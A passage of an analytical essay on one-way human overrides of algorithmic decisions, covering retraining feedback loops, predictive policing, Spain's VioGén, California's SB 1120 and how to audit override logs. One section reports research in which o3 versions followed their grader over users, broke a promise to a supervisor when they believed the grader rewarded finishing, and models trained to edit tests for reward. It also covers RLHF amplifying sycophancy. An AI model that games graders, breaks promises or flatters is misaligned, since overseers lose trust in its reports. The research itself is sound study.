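The two fraud rows could describe the same bank, differing only in whether its engineers leave uninvestigated alerts blank or fill them in. Leaving them blank is safer because anyone who opens the file can see what is missing.

### Retraining on one-way overrides

Take the earlier model that reviews 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 warrant action, and flags 26% of them. Staff accept every flag and turn a random 20% of clears into flags, so they act in 40.8% of cases. The institution trains a new model on those decisions, and the new model flags 40.8% of cases. Staff still override 20% of its clears. If f is the share of cases a model flags and q is the share of clears that staff override, the next model flags:

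f′ = f + q(1 − f)

The table follows four models, assuming that the added flags have nothing to do with whether a case warrants action.

| Model | Model flags | Staff act on | Overrides, share of all cases | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 40.8% | 14.8% | 82% |
| Second | 40.8% | 52.6% | 11.8% | 70% |
| Third | 52.6% | 62.1% | 9.5% | 60% |
| Fourth | 62.1% | 69.7% | 7.6% | 52% |

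The cases are the same in every round, so the override rate falls by almost half only because staff have fewer clears left to override. A manager would see staff agreeing with the model 92% of the time instead of 85%, and could easily conclude that retraining had improved the model. ICE's edits to its tool reduced overrides in a similar way.

The example also assumes that each new model flags the same share of cases as staff acted on, which not every model would do. Staff acted on only a fifth of the cases that the first model cleared, and the files contain nothing that distinguishes that fifth from the rest. A model that picks the more common label for each type of case would still clear all of them, and the flagged share would stay at 26%. The loop starts if developers choose a threshold that reproduces the staff's overall rate of action.

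Real overrides are easier for a model to learn because they usually follow a pattern. If staff override every "clear" result for people with a certain kind of conviction, the next model can reproduce those overrides exactly.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a related process with hospital records. The model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors may move the patient to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result, which makes the prediction look correct in the record. As with one-way overrides, these errors change labels in only one direction, from survival to death.

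Researchers retrained the model every year on data running to 2019, under the worst-case assumption that every false alarm led to a death. The model became worse at ranking patients, although it could appear stable or even improved when measured against the recorded outcomes. With a false positive rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression because it had more capacity to fit the false labels. The researchers also tried three methods for finding mislabeled cases on a separate set of credit data, and none found these errors more often than chance.

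The damage may be much smaller in practice. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses to predict which patients will deteriorate. Its labels err in the opposite direction, because successful treatment makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. The researchers reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. The false labels lowered the AUC by less than 2% each time the model was retrained, but the losses added up.

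That result is reassuring for a hospital whose alerts seldom change the outcome. In the setting that best matched CHARTwatch, an alert had about a 10% chance of saving a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated. The result is less reassuring for an office whose staff change 15% of all labels in the first round.

### Learning from one-sided feedback

Missing outcomes make learning harder even when nobody overrides the model. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner that gets feedback only on the items it accepts. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as tasting or discarding each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the second kind. Releasing a person in a detention case corresponds to tasting the apple, as does investigating an alert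 in fraud detection.

A learner that finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it can correct the mistake of accepting a bad apple, but not the mistake of discarding a good one. If exactly one variety among a vast number is rotten, a learner that tastes every unfamiliar variety will make one mistake, then avoid that variety. If exactly one variety is good, a learner that discards unfamiliar apples will throw it away every time and never correct the error. With feedback on every apple, including the discarded ones, one mistake would be enough to learn either rule.

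The solution is to taste some of the apples that seem bad. Suppose that with full feedback, a learner would wrongly taste at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋, out of T apples in total. With one-sided feedback, it tastes each apple it would normally discard with probability p. This adds at most pT unnecessary tastes. The learner also throws away up to about 1/p good apples for each mistake it needs to discover, or M₋/p in total. The sum of these two costs is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), which gives the limit that Long and colleagues proved:

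expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

For 10,000 apples and at most 10 mistakes of each kind under full feedback, the learner should taste about 3% of the apples it would otherwise discard. The limit on its total mistakes is then about 642, up from 20 under full feedback, but mistakes grow more slowly than the number of apples, so the error rate still falls over time. Raman and colleagues proved a similar result for noisy labels, where even the best available rule makes some mistakes. The learner's mistakes beyond those of the best rule grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

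These guarantees depend on the learner being able to test the cases it would normally reject. A detention tool could recommend releasing a random 3% of the people it would otherwise flag, but if officers detained those people anyway, the tool would learn nothing from the experiment.

### Runaway loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as one officer covering two neighborhoods. An urn holds red balls for one neighborhood and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same color.

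When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each one receives settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each color the urn started with. No one can tell from the records that the rates are equal. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second neighborhood eventually gets every patrol, even though its correct share, in proportion to crime, is 52.4%.

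Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they come from both neighborhoods wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that these reports cannot remove the error entirely, but under their formula it can become small. If reported and discovered crimes count equally in the example above, the second neighborhood gets 53.6% of patrols. This figure assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rates in both neighborhoods, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

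One correction is to drop some discovered crimes before they reach the model. If an officer spends 90% of his time in one neighborhood and 10% in another, the police drop 90% of the crimes he discovers in the first and 10% of those he discovers in the second. Suppose he patrols for 1,000 days and discovers a crime on 10% of his days in each neighborhood. He finds 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. After the correction, nine remain from each, so the records correctly show equal rates.

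They tested this with simulated drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The top area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model eventually sent every patrol there when it used only discovered crimes. With the correction, it settled near the right share. PredPol, a commercial program, gave very different results from one simulated run to the next. With the correction, its predictions fluctuated around the right share. The correction might not work if officers are better at finding crime in some areas than in others.

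Everyone in this model accepts all of its advice, so complete deference can also produce a runaway loop. Selective deference can create the same gap in the records. If a bank never investigated alerts about its most profitable customers, it would confirm no fraud among them, and a model trained on its confirmed cases would learn to clear those customers.

### When a loop settles and when it grows

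In the retraining example, the flagged share climbs toward 100% because nothing ever lowers it. If staff also discard a random share r of flags, it settles where the two kinds of override cancel out:

f* = q / (q + r)

With q at 20% and r at 5%, the model ends up flagging 80% of cases. With both at 20%, it flags 50%, although only 20% of cases warrant action. Equal override rates in both directions stop the growth, but they don't make the model accurate.

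Labels made independently of the model and staff are more useful. Suppose that reviewers correctly judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output or the staff's decision. If they supply half the labels in each round and staff decisions supply the rest, the flagged share settles at about 33%. If they supply only a fifth, it settles at about 56%.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit for models that learn partly from their own outputs. Each round adds m new human labels and k labels from the current model. If training shifts a quantity such as the flagged share by at most δ from its value in the data, then over any number of rounds the total shift cannot exceed:

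δ × (m + k) / m

With one human label for every four from the model, the limit is five times δ. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit. The proof assumes the new human labels come from the same unbiased source as the original ones, so decisions by staff who always favor the institution would not provide the same protection.

The shift δ is small when a model reproduces the mix of labels in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of doctors and nurses who look identical, where two-thirds of the photographs show nurses. A model that picks the likeliest label would tag every new photograph as a nurse, increasing the share of nurse labels in the next dataset. A model that matched the proportions would tag two-thirds of the new photographs as nurses and leave the mix unchanged.

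Picking the most likely label can therefore suppress or amplify one-way overrides. If staff override 20% of clears for a certain type of case, the next model will still clear cases of that type. If staff override 60%, it will flag every case of that type.

Keeping old data also slows the damage, if the institution collected it before the loop began. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates made the model significantly worse when they replaced older cases with new ones, but that update frequency made no significant difference when they kept all the data.

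### Language models trained on approval

Developers use human approval to train the language models behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Detention data uses an officer's decision as a proxy for the person's later behavior, whereas RLHF trains a language model to produce responses that reviewers approve. If reviewers approve only responses that suit their organization, training rewards the model for suiting the organization.

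Even a slight bias among reviewers can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a model initially gives an answer favorable to a company half the time, and reviewers prefer that answer in 55% of comparisons. In a standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds of the favorable answer by (55/45) raised to the power 1/β, where β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the trained model gives the favorable answer 88% of the time.

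*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same kind of idealized training, with unlimited data and exact optimization. It traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, to the preferences in the data rather than to a failure of the reward model. A more accurate reward model would not solve the problem, because it would also predict the reviewers' bias more accurately. Real training only approximates this ideal case, so it could amplify sycophancy less.

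Reviewers may make a model more loyal to the company without rewarding loyalty directly. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that reinforcement learning can amplify traits that the reward does not target. They use the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it correlates with reproductive success. Its predictions closely matched the changes they measured in language models during training. By the same logic, if reviewers reward polite answers, and polite answers also tend to be less critical of the company, training could make the model less critical.

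### Models that follow their graders

A model's grader is the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that tries to satisfy it behaves just like one that tries to help users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and taught a second copy the reverse. The difference in the copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows.

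They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The tests also covered honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

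| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted in both conditions, so the late version was mostly following the grader. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained models on coding tasks in which they could earn rewards by editing the tests. Its version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

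The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. *Physics of RL* suggests it might grow with more varied tasks. In a toy model of training, variety made reward-seeking more likely to dominate, presumably because aiming for what the grader rewards works on every task.

### From graders to institutions

None of this shows that training on approval makes models loyal to an institution. In the o3 tests, when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader's. When leadership's preferences conflicted with those of users, how often the model favored each changed comparatively little during training. The grader in the documents was also an automated process, not a group of employees with a stake in the answers.

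Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing institutional loyalty by building a model to please OpenAI's leadership. They instructed a model to act on leadership's behalf, kept only the attempts whose final action matched leadership's preference, and trained on those. The resulting model favored leadership over users, the grader and EU law.

Keeping only the outputs that suit one party is a form of selective approval, so the experiment shows that selectively approved data can produce a model biased toward that party. But the researchers also told the original model whom to serve and made it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing leadership as its own goal. Ordinary reviewers do neither, so their approval alone might have a weaker effect.

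Tests of whether commercial models favor their makers give mixed results. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models respond to news of controversies involving their own maker with how they respond to news of controversies involving other companies. On a scale where 1 means complete partiality toward the maker and 0 means none, xAI's models scored 0.15.

*Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely large language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company a post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. Claude's result may not reflect bias toward its maker, since a model from another company might also rate Anthropic's prospects more highly. *The Quiet Bundling*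 found that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not rate their own company's code more favorably.

When models do favor their makers, approval training may not be the reason. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company they were told had made them. Giving a model a false identity reversed its preference. Models told that they were a fictional system called Kingo strongly preferred its maker, a fictional company that reviewers could not have trained them to favor.

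Researchers could test the effect of selective approval directly by training two copies of one model on the same prompts. Reviewers for the first copy would approve only responses that favored a particular organization, while reviewers for the second would approve accurate responses whether or not they favored it. The researchers could then compare the copies on new questions where accuracy and the organization's interests conflict. They would also need to repeat the questions without naming the organization as the model's maker, to separate the effect of approval from the effect of telling the model who made it.

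## Why do institutions defer in one direction, and when is that justified?

People who review a model's outputs, for training or for casework, can favor one kind of output without anyone telling them to. One reason is that they are more likely to be blamed for some mistakes than others. If an officer releases someone who then commits a crime, his boss and the press can see it, but a needless detention usually stays hidden.

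### Unequal blame

Suppose an agency considers a missed case twice as harmful as a needless detention. Its officers should then detain anyone whose risk is above one third. One officer expects to be blamed for every miss but for only one in ten needless detentions. A miss is therefore 20 times as bad for him as a needless detention, and he does best by detaining anyone whose risk is above about 5%. He would override many of the tool's recommendations to release people, even if he agreed with the agency about the harms and with the tool about the risks.

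The best evidence that blame matters comes from the bail studies by Angelova and colleagues and by Albright. Judges were more likely to follow advice to detain just before elections, and Kentucky judges became more lenient once the state recommended leniency. Neither finding isolates fear of blame, though. Judges might follow the advice because they take it as a statement of policy, or detain more people before an election because they think voters want them to.

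### Money, staffing and liability

U.S. Bank capped its alerts mainly to save on investigators, whereas a health insurer saves by not paying for care. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes insurers' coverage algorithms as trained on data "optimized for cost containment". A model built that way could favor the insurer before anyone overrides it. Staff who accepted all its outputs would look even-handed in an override table despite this bias.

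Legal liability affects how much each error costs an institution. Monahan points to ERISA, the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, which overrides many state laws and limits what patients can recover. A patient who wins usually gets the benefit the plan should have paid, without compensation for the harm the denial caused. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims worth $10,000 each, and five patients sue and win. The insurer pays $50,000 of the $1 million it owed, plus legal costs.

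Liability can also push institutions the other way, since U.S. Bank paid hundreds of millions of dollars in penalties for ignoring alerts. But these examples only show what institutions stand to gain or lose. To show that liability causes one-way overrides, researchers would need to find staff who changed their decisions when the law changed.

### Prior belief and the Dutch experiments

Staff may also accept an output because it confirms what they already think of the person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this tendency, called selective adherence, and automation bias in three survey experiments. Each participant acted as a member of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The instructions described the scores as 95% accurate.

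The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 Dutch citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
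| 2 (March 2020) | 904 Dutch citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 Dutch civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the studies. The small differences in the first two could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. Most people in every group followed the written evaluation. These results don't rule out automation bias among people who use a reliable system every day, as pilots do. The researchers expect deference to grow as officials gain experience with such tools.

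In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent followed the low score and let her go.

| Group | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, everyone (792 people) | 8.6% | 12.3% |
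| Study 2, score from algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, everyone (1,203 people) | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Study 2 provides weak evidence of selective adherence among citizens, who were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The p-value was 0.04 on a one-sided test and 0.083 on the more usual two-sided test. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In the algorithm group, 23 of 216 participants let the teacher with the Dutch name go, and 22 of 189 let the teacher with the Moroccan name go. The difference in this effect between the algorithm and consultant groups was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people treat algorithms differently from consultants, and it provides little evidence about algorithms on their own.

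The civil servants in study 3 did the opposite and were less likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims for scrutiny with an algorithm that counted nationality as a risk factor, and officials had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the survey began on February 2.

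About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. The 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's score about as often as the consultants' (6.9% and 8.8%). This supports the idea that the scandal made people wary of algorithms, but that wariness doesn't explain the result for the teachers' names. Civil servants might also have answered cautiously because the panel that surveyed them had links to the government, or their training might have made them less prejudiced. Both the type of participant and the date changed in the third study, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

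Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review two American studies that are closer to selective deference because they cover advice in both directions. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. Stevenson found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override low risk scores for Black defendants than similar scores for white defendants.

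None of these studies varied whether the advice served the institution's interests. An experiment could do so by telling half the participants that the school had to cut its budget and the other half that it was short of teachers. If the first group followed low scores more often than the second, and high scores less often, that would be selective deference, regardless of the teachers' names.

### Unequal costs and the threshold

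The strongest justification for leaning in one direction is that one error often does more harm than the other. Let p be the probability that a case warrants action, C_FN the cost of a miss, and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN, while acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is therefore better when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An agency is therefore justified in acting on cases with a 25% risk, even though three out of four will be false alarms.

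The formula assumes that action always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a share e of it, the threshold becomes:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN)

If everything else stays the same but the action works only half the time, the threshold for acting rises from 20% to 33%. An agency that defends a low threshold by citing the severity of the crimes it fears therefore also needs evidence that its action prevents them. It needs to count the harm to other people as well as to itself. A detained person may lose his job and home, but neither loss appears in the agency's budget.

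When one type of error does more harm than the other, an institution can justify changing the threshold, but not overriding individual outputs in one direction. Suppose an agency's calibrated tool flags cases with a risk above 50%, although a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm. The tool clears 1,000 cases, of which 200 have a risk of 35% and 800 have a risk of 5%. The agency could lower the threshold to 20%, which would flag the 200 higher-risk cases, or staff could override the tool on 200 of the cleared cases chosen at random.

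| | Misses caught | Added false alarms | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 20% | 70 | 130 | 280 | 130 |
| Override 200 clears at random | 22 | 178 | 88 | 178 |

Each false alarm counts as one unit of harm and each miss as four. Both policies add 200 actions and weigh the two errors the same way, but the random overrides cause more harm than they prevent.

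### When staff know more than the model

Staff can do better than a threshold if they have information the score lacks. Comparing their decisions with the model's ROC curve can show whether they do better. Suppose a case is scored at a 10% risk of violence, below the 20% threshold, and is cleared. An officer then learns of a new threat, of a kind three times as common in cases that end in violence as in cases that don't. This triples the odds of violence from 1:9 to 3:9 and raises the probability to 25%, so the officer should override the clearance.

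The same reasoning applies in the other direction. If a case scores 25% and the officer learns a reassuring fact that is a third as common in cases that end in violence as in cases that don't, the probability falls to 10%, and he should override the flag. An agency that allows only the first kind of override needs a reason to distrust the second.

A rule that lets staff raise an AI's risk rating but not lower it may be justified. Reassuring facts can be easier to fake than alarming ones, as when a violent man says he has moved away. Staff may also have a motive to lower ratings wrongly, since overworked police could do so to avoid extra patrols. A ban on lowering ratings can then prevent more errors than it causes, though it leaves every mistakenly high rating in place.

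### Spain's VioGén system

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a man, police use VioGén to assess the risk that he will attack her again. Officers fill in a form, and the system assigns a risk level. A higher level brings the woman more protection, such as regular patrols near her home, and closer monitoring of the man, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

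The current protocol for VioGén, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since June 30, 2025, lets police officers "modify" the system's result when they have information that justifies it. Officers make the final decision under the protocol's rules, whether or not they agree with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* confirms that officers can raise a score by hand. Neither source establishes that officers are forbidden to lower a level, although VioGén has a reputation for allowing police only to raise it.

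If there is such a ban, the protocol suggests a good reason for it. Under the protocol, police record whether the woman has withdrawn her complaint, gone back to living with the man, or declined protection, because these facts may affect her safety. An officer might read any of them as a sign that the danger has passed, even though the man may have pressured her into it.

It is also unclear which direction favors the police. Raising a woman's risk level creates work, because the protocol makes certain protective measures compulsory at each level. But the police will face blame if a man kills a woman they rated as low risk. They therefore have a reason to lower levels to save work and a reason to raise them to avoid blame. A rule against lowering levels would protect women whose levels the police might otherwise lower to save work.

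Officers rarely used their power to depart from the score. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study that found they had kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. They therefore raised the score in at most one case in 20, which was too few to correct a tool that broadly underestimated risk.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, found that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it, and attributed this to the algorithm giving too little weight to psychological violence. Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating, according to López Quiroga's *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (2026). A low share of high ratings doesn't prove that the threshold for those ratings is wrong, because that depends on how many women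 at the lower levels are attacked again and how many attacks more protection would have prevented.

Individual deaths can't settle the question either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who went to the police in January 2025 about threats from her former partner and died the next month. The failure to protect her was terrible, but even a well-chosen threshold will leave some people with too little protection.

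The cost formula shows why killings are hard to plan for. According to the Interior Ministry, about 0.03% of 814,000 reported victims, or roughly 240 women, had been killed after an assessment (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). At that average risk, preventing killings would alone justify a protective measure only if a killing counted more than 3,300 times as much as a needless measure. Many people would accept that ratio for an occasional phone call or patrol. The case for protection is also stronger than this calculation suggests, because some measures had already lowered the death rate and because protection prevents lesser attacks too.

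Limited police capacity complicates this argument. Spain had about 110,000 active cases in 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). If police have a fixed number of patrols, protecting one woman more closely means protecting another less. Officers who raised risk levels without new information would move patrols away from women at greater risk, so a false alarm could also lead to a death.

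The 2025 protocol partly addressed the problem by changing the risk levels for everyone. It abolished the lowest rating, "no risk detected", partly because some women with that rating had later suffered attacks that could be serious. All cases now start at low risk or above. An official quoted by the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) said the new system also has more risk indicators and better-calibrated algorithms. These changes can affect every underrated case, including those where the officer would have accepted the score.

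The protocol also rules out machine learning and keeps the cutoffs fixed while the system is in use, so officers' overrides don't automatically shape later scores. Officials revise the tool by hand. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported on December 3 that the Interior Ministry was preparing another protocol for the next government to introduce, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. Such cases can show what earlier versions missed, but to weight each factor properly, the ministry also needs to know how common it is among women whose partners did not try to kill them.

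### Laws that require a clinician to deny care

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is a clearer example of a one-way rule. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) lets an insurer's staff approve a request for care, but only a physician or another qualified clinician may deny or modify one for reasons of medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds.

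One sentence of the law allows only a clinician to make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include approvals. But the law elsewhere refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring them to be clinicians, so the clinician requirement seems to apply mainly to denials.

This asymmetry works against the insurer's financial interest, because it makes denials slower and more expensive to issue. *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, presents the purpose as protecting access to necessary treatment. But insurers may approve some unnecessary care without a clinician's review, and patients eventually pay for it through premiums.

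The clinician's review should also add information, because the law requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the provider the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for a denial, which changes who can be blamed. Deadlines of five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones limit how much the insurer can gain by delaying.

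A clinician who approves every proposed denial does not change the error rates. KFF Health News notes press reports of algorithms denying claims rapidly, apparently with little human review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a federal case against a claims administrator accused of denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. California can fine insurers that break its rules, but to tell whether clinicians are actually reviewing claims, a regulator would need to know how long they spend on each file and how often they reject a proposed denial.

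By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to a KFF count cited by Digital Health Insights. The laws vary. Illinois, for example, requires a "clinical peer" to make adverse decisions about medical necessity. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a health professional to review such denials.

State laws have a large gap because most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, which ERISA generally exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order alone can't override these laws. In May 2026, KFF still considered it an open question whether the federal government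 could block state consumer protections in this area.

### Criteria for a justified one-way rule

Whether a one-way rule is justified depends first on whose interests its designers considered. SB 1120 takes account of patients whom a wrongful denial would harm, while U.S. Bank set its caps mainly with its own costs in mind. A rule that favors the institution needs stronger evidence than one that restrains it, because the institution would have had a reason to adopt the favorable rule even if the rule did no good.

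The institution should also declare the rule, so that the people affected can challenge the value judgment behind it. California set out its rule in a statute. Spain publishes its protocol, but the psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. Withholding the formula may stop people from gaming the form, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether officers' changes improve the assessments.

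Institutions need to measure both kinds of error, and this is the hardest requirement to meet. Spain counts killings and repeat attacks, but when a protected woman isn't attacked, no one knows whether she needed the protection. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy but doesn't specify which errors they must count. California's regulator will audit denial rates, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (2025). A denial rate alone can't show how many denials were wrong or how much unnecessary care the insurer approved.

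Finally, the institution should ask whether moving the threshold would work better than one-way overrides. If a tool underrates a whole class of cases, as Eticas says VioGén does with psychological violence, the institution should change the score or the threshold and keep overrides for facts the form doesn't capture. SB 1120 addresses a different problem, because even if California required a higher threshold for denials, the insurer would still control the model and profit from its mistakes. Requiring a clinician's independent judgment before a denial makes sense in that case, provided the clinician is free to disagree with the model.

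ICE's practice before June 2017 did badly on these criteria, since the agency did not check the tool against outcomes or show detainees the tool's recommendations. If the agency believed that missed hearings and crimes were serious enough to justify more detention, it could have said so openly and set a threshold to match.

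## How can selective deference be detected and corrected?

To check for selective deference, an institution needs a record of the model's original advice. ICE used 19 versions of its algorithm in about four years, so a reviewer who knew only the latest version could not tell what an officer had seen. The institution should save each output as soon as the model produces it, in a file that staff and managers can't edit. The file should include the raw score, the threshold, the version number and the recommendations the model could make.

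It should also include every run, because staff can change an output by changing the inputs. The Central Bank of Bahrain's credit rating rule, *CA-5.8.39*, directs banks to monitor cases where staff excluded variables or altered inputs, as well as ordinary overrides. A caseworker who re-enters a family's answers until the risk level rises has overridden the model, even if the final log shows agreement.

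The next step is to write down which direction the institution favors before calculating anything. Otherwise, an auditor who finds lopsided results can usually think of an interest that fits them. Spanish police, for example, might raise a woman's risk level to avoid blame or lower it to save work.

The auditor can then calculate override rates separately for flags and clears, comparing cases at similar distances from the threshold because people disagree more about close calls. If most flags score far above the threshold and most clears fall just below it, staff will override a larger share of clears even if they treat close flags and close clears alike. Cases without a recommendation and cases where the law leaves staff no choice each need a separate row.

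### A log of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to score 1,000 claims from 0 to 100 for the risk of overpayment. The model flags claims that score 50 or more, recommending that the agency demand repayment. The agency has recorded in advance that these demands favor it because they bring in money. An independent panel later reviews all the files without seeing the scores or decisions, and judges which claims warranted repayment.

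| Score | Model's output | Claims | Overrides | Override rate | Claims warranting repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100 | Flag | 200 | 2 | 1% | 150 |
| 50–59 | Flag | 100 | 4 | 4% | 55 |
| 40–49 | Clear | 150 | 45 | 30% | 65 |
| 0–39 | Clear | 550 | 33 | 6% | 50 |

Staff overrode 11% of clears but only 2% of flags, a gap that isn't visible in the unremarkable overall override rate of 8.4%. The gap is too large to be chance. Distance from the threshold doesn't explain it either, because staff overrode 30% of clears and 4% of flags within ten points of the threshold.

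If staff simply believe that a missed overpayment does more harm than a mistaken demand, their overrides should cluster just below the threshold. Many do, but 33 of the 78 cleared claims they overrode scored below 40, where fewer than one claim in ten warranted repayment.

The last step is to compare the result with the model's own ROC curve. By itself, the model caught 205 of the 320 overpayments (64%) and wrongly flagged 95 of the other 680 claims (14%). The panel found that 23 of the 78 overridden clears warranted repayment, as did two of the six overridden flags. With the overrides, the agency demanded repayment for 226 of the overpayments (71%) and 146 of the other claims (21%).

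If the agency had instead ignored its staff and flagged a random 60% of the claims scoring in the 40s, it would have made the same number of unwarranted demands but caught 244 overpayments (76%). The overrides therefore put the agency below the model's curve. The difference is only 18 claims and could partly be luck, so the agency should repeat the comparison on later logs before drawing a firm conclusion.

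A check for selective deference should also compare decisions across groups of people. The CSG Justice Center, which advises American criminal justice agencies, recommends comparing decisions by race, ethnicity and gender every six months. In its guidelines, the Center warns that judges may raise risk levels more readily for Black people even when a tool predicts equally well for Black and white people.

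### Random samples of unreviewed cases

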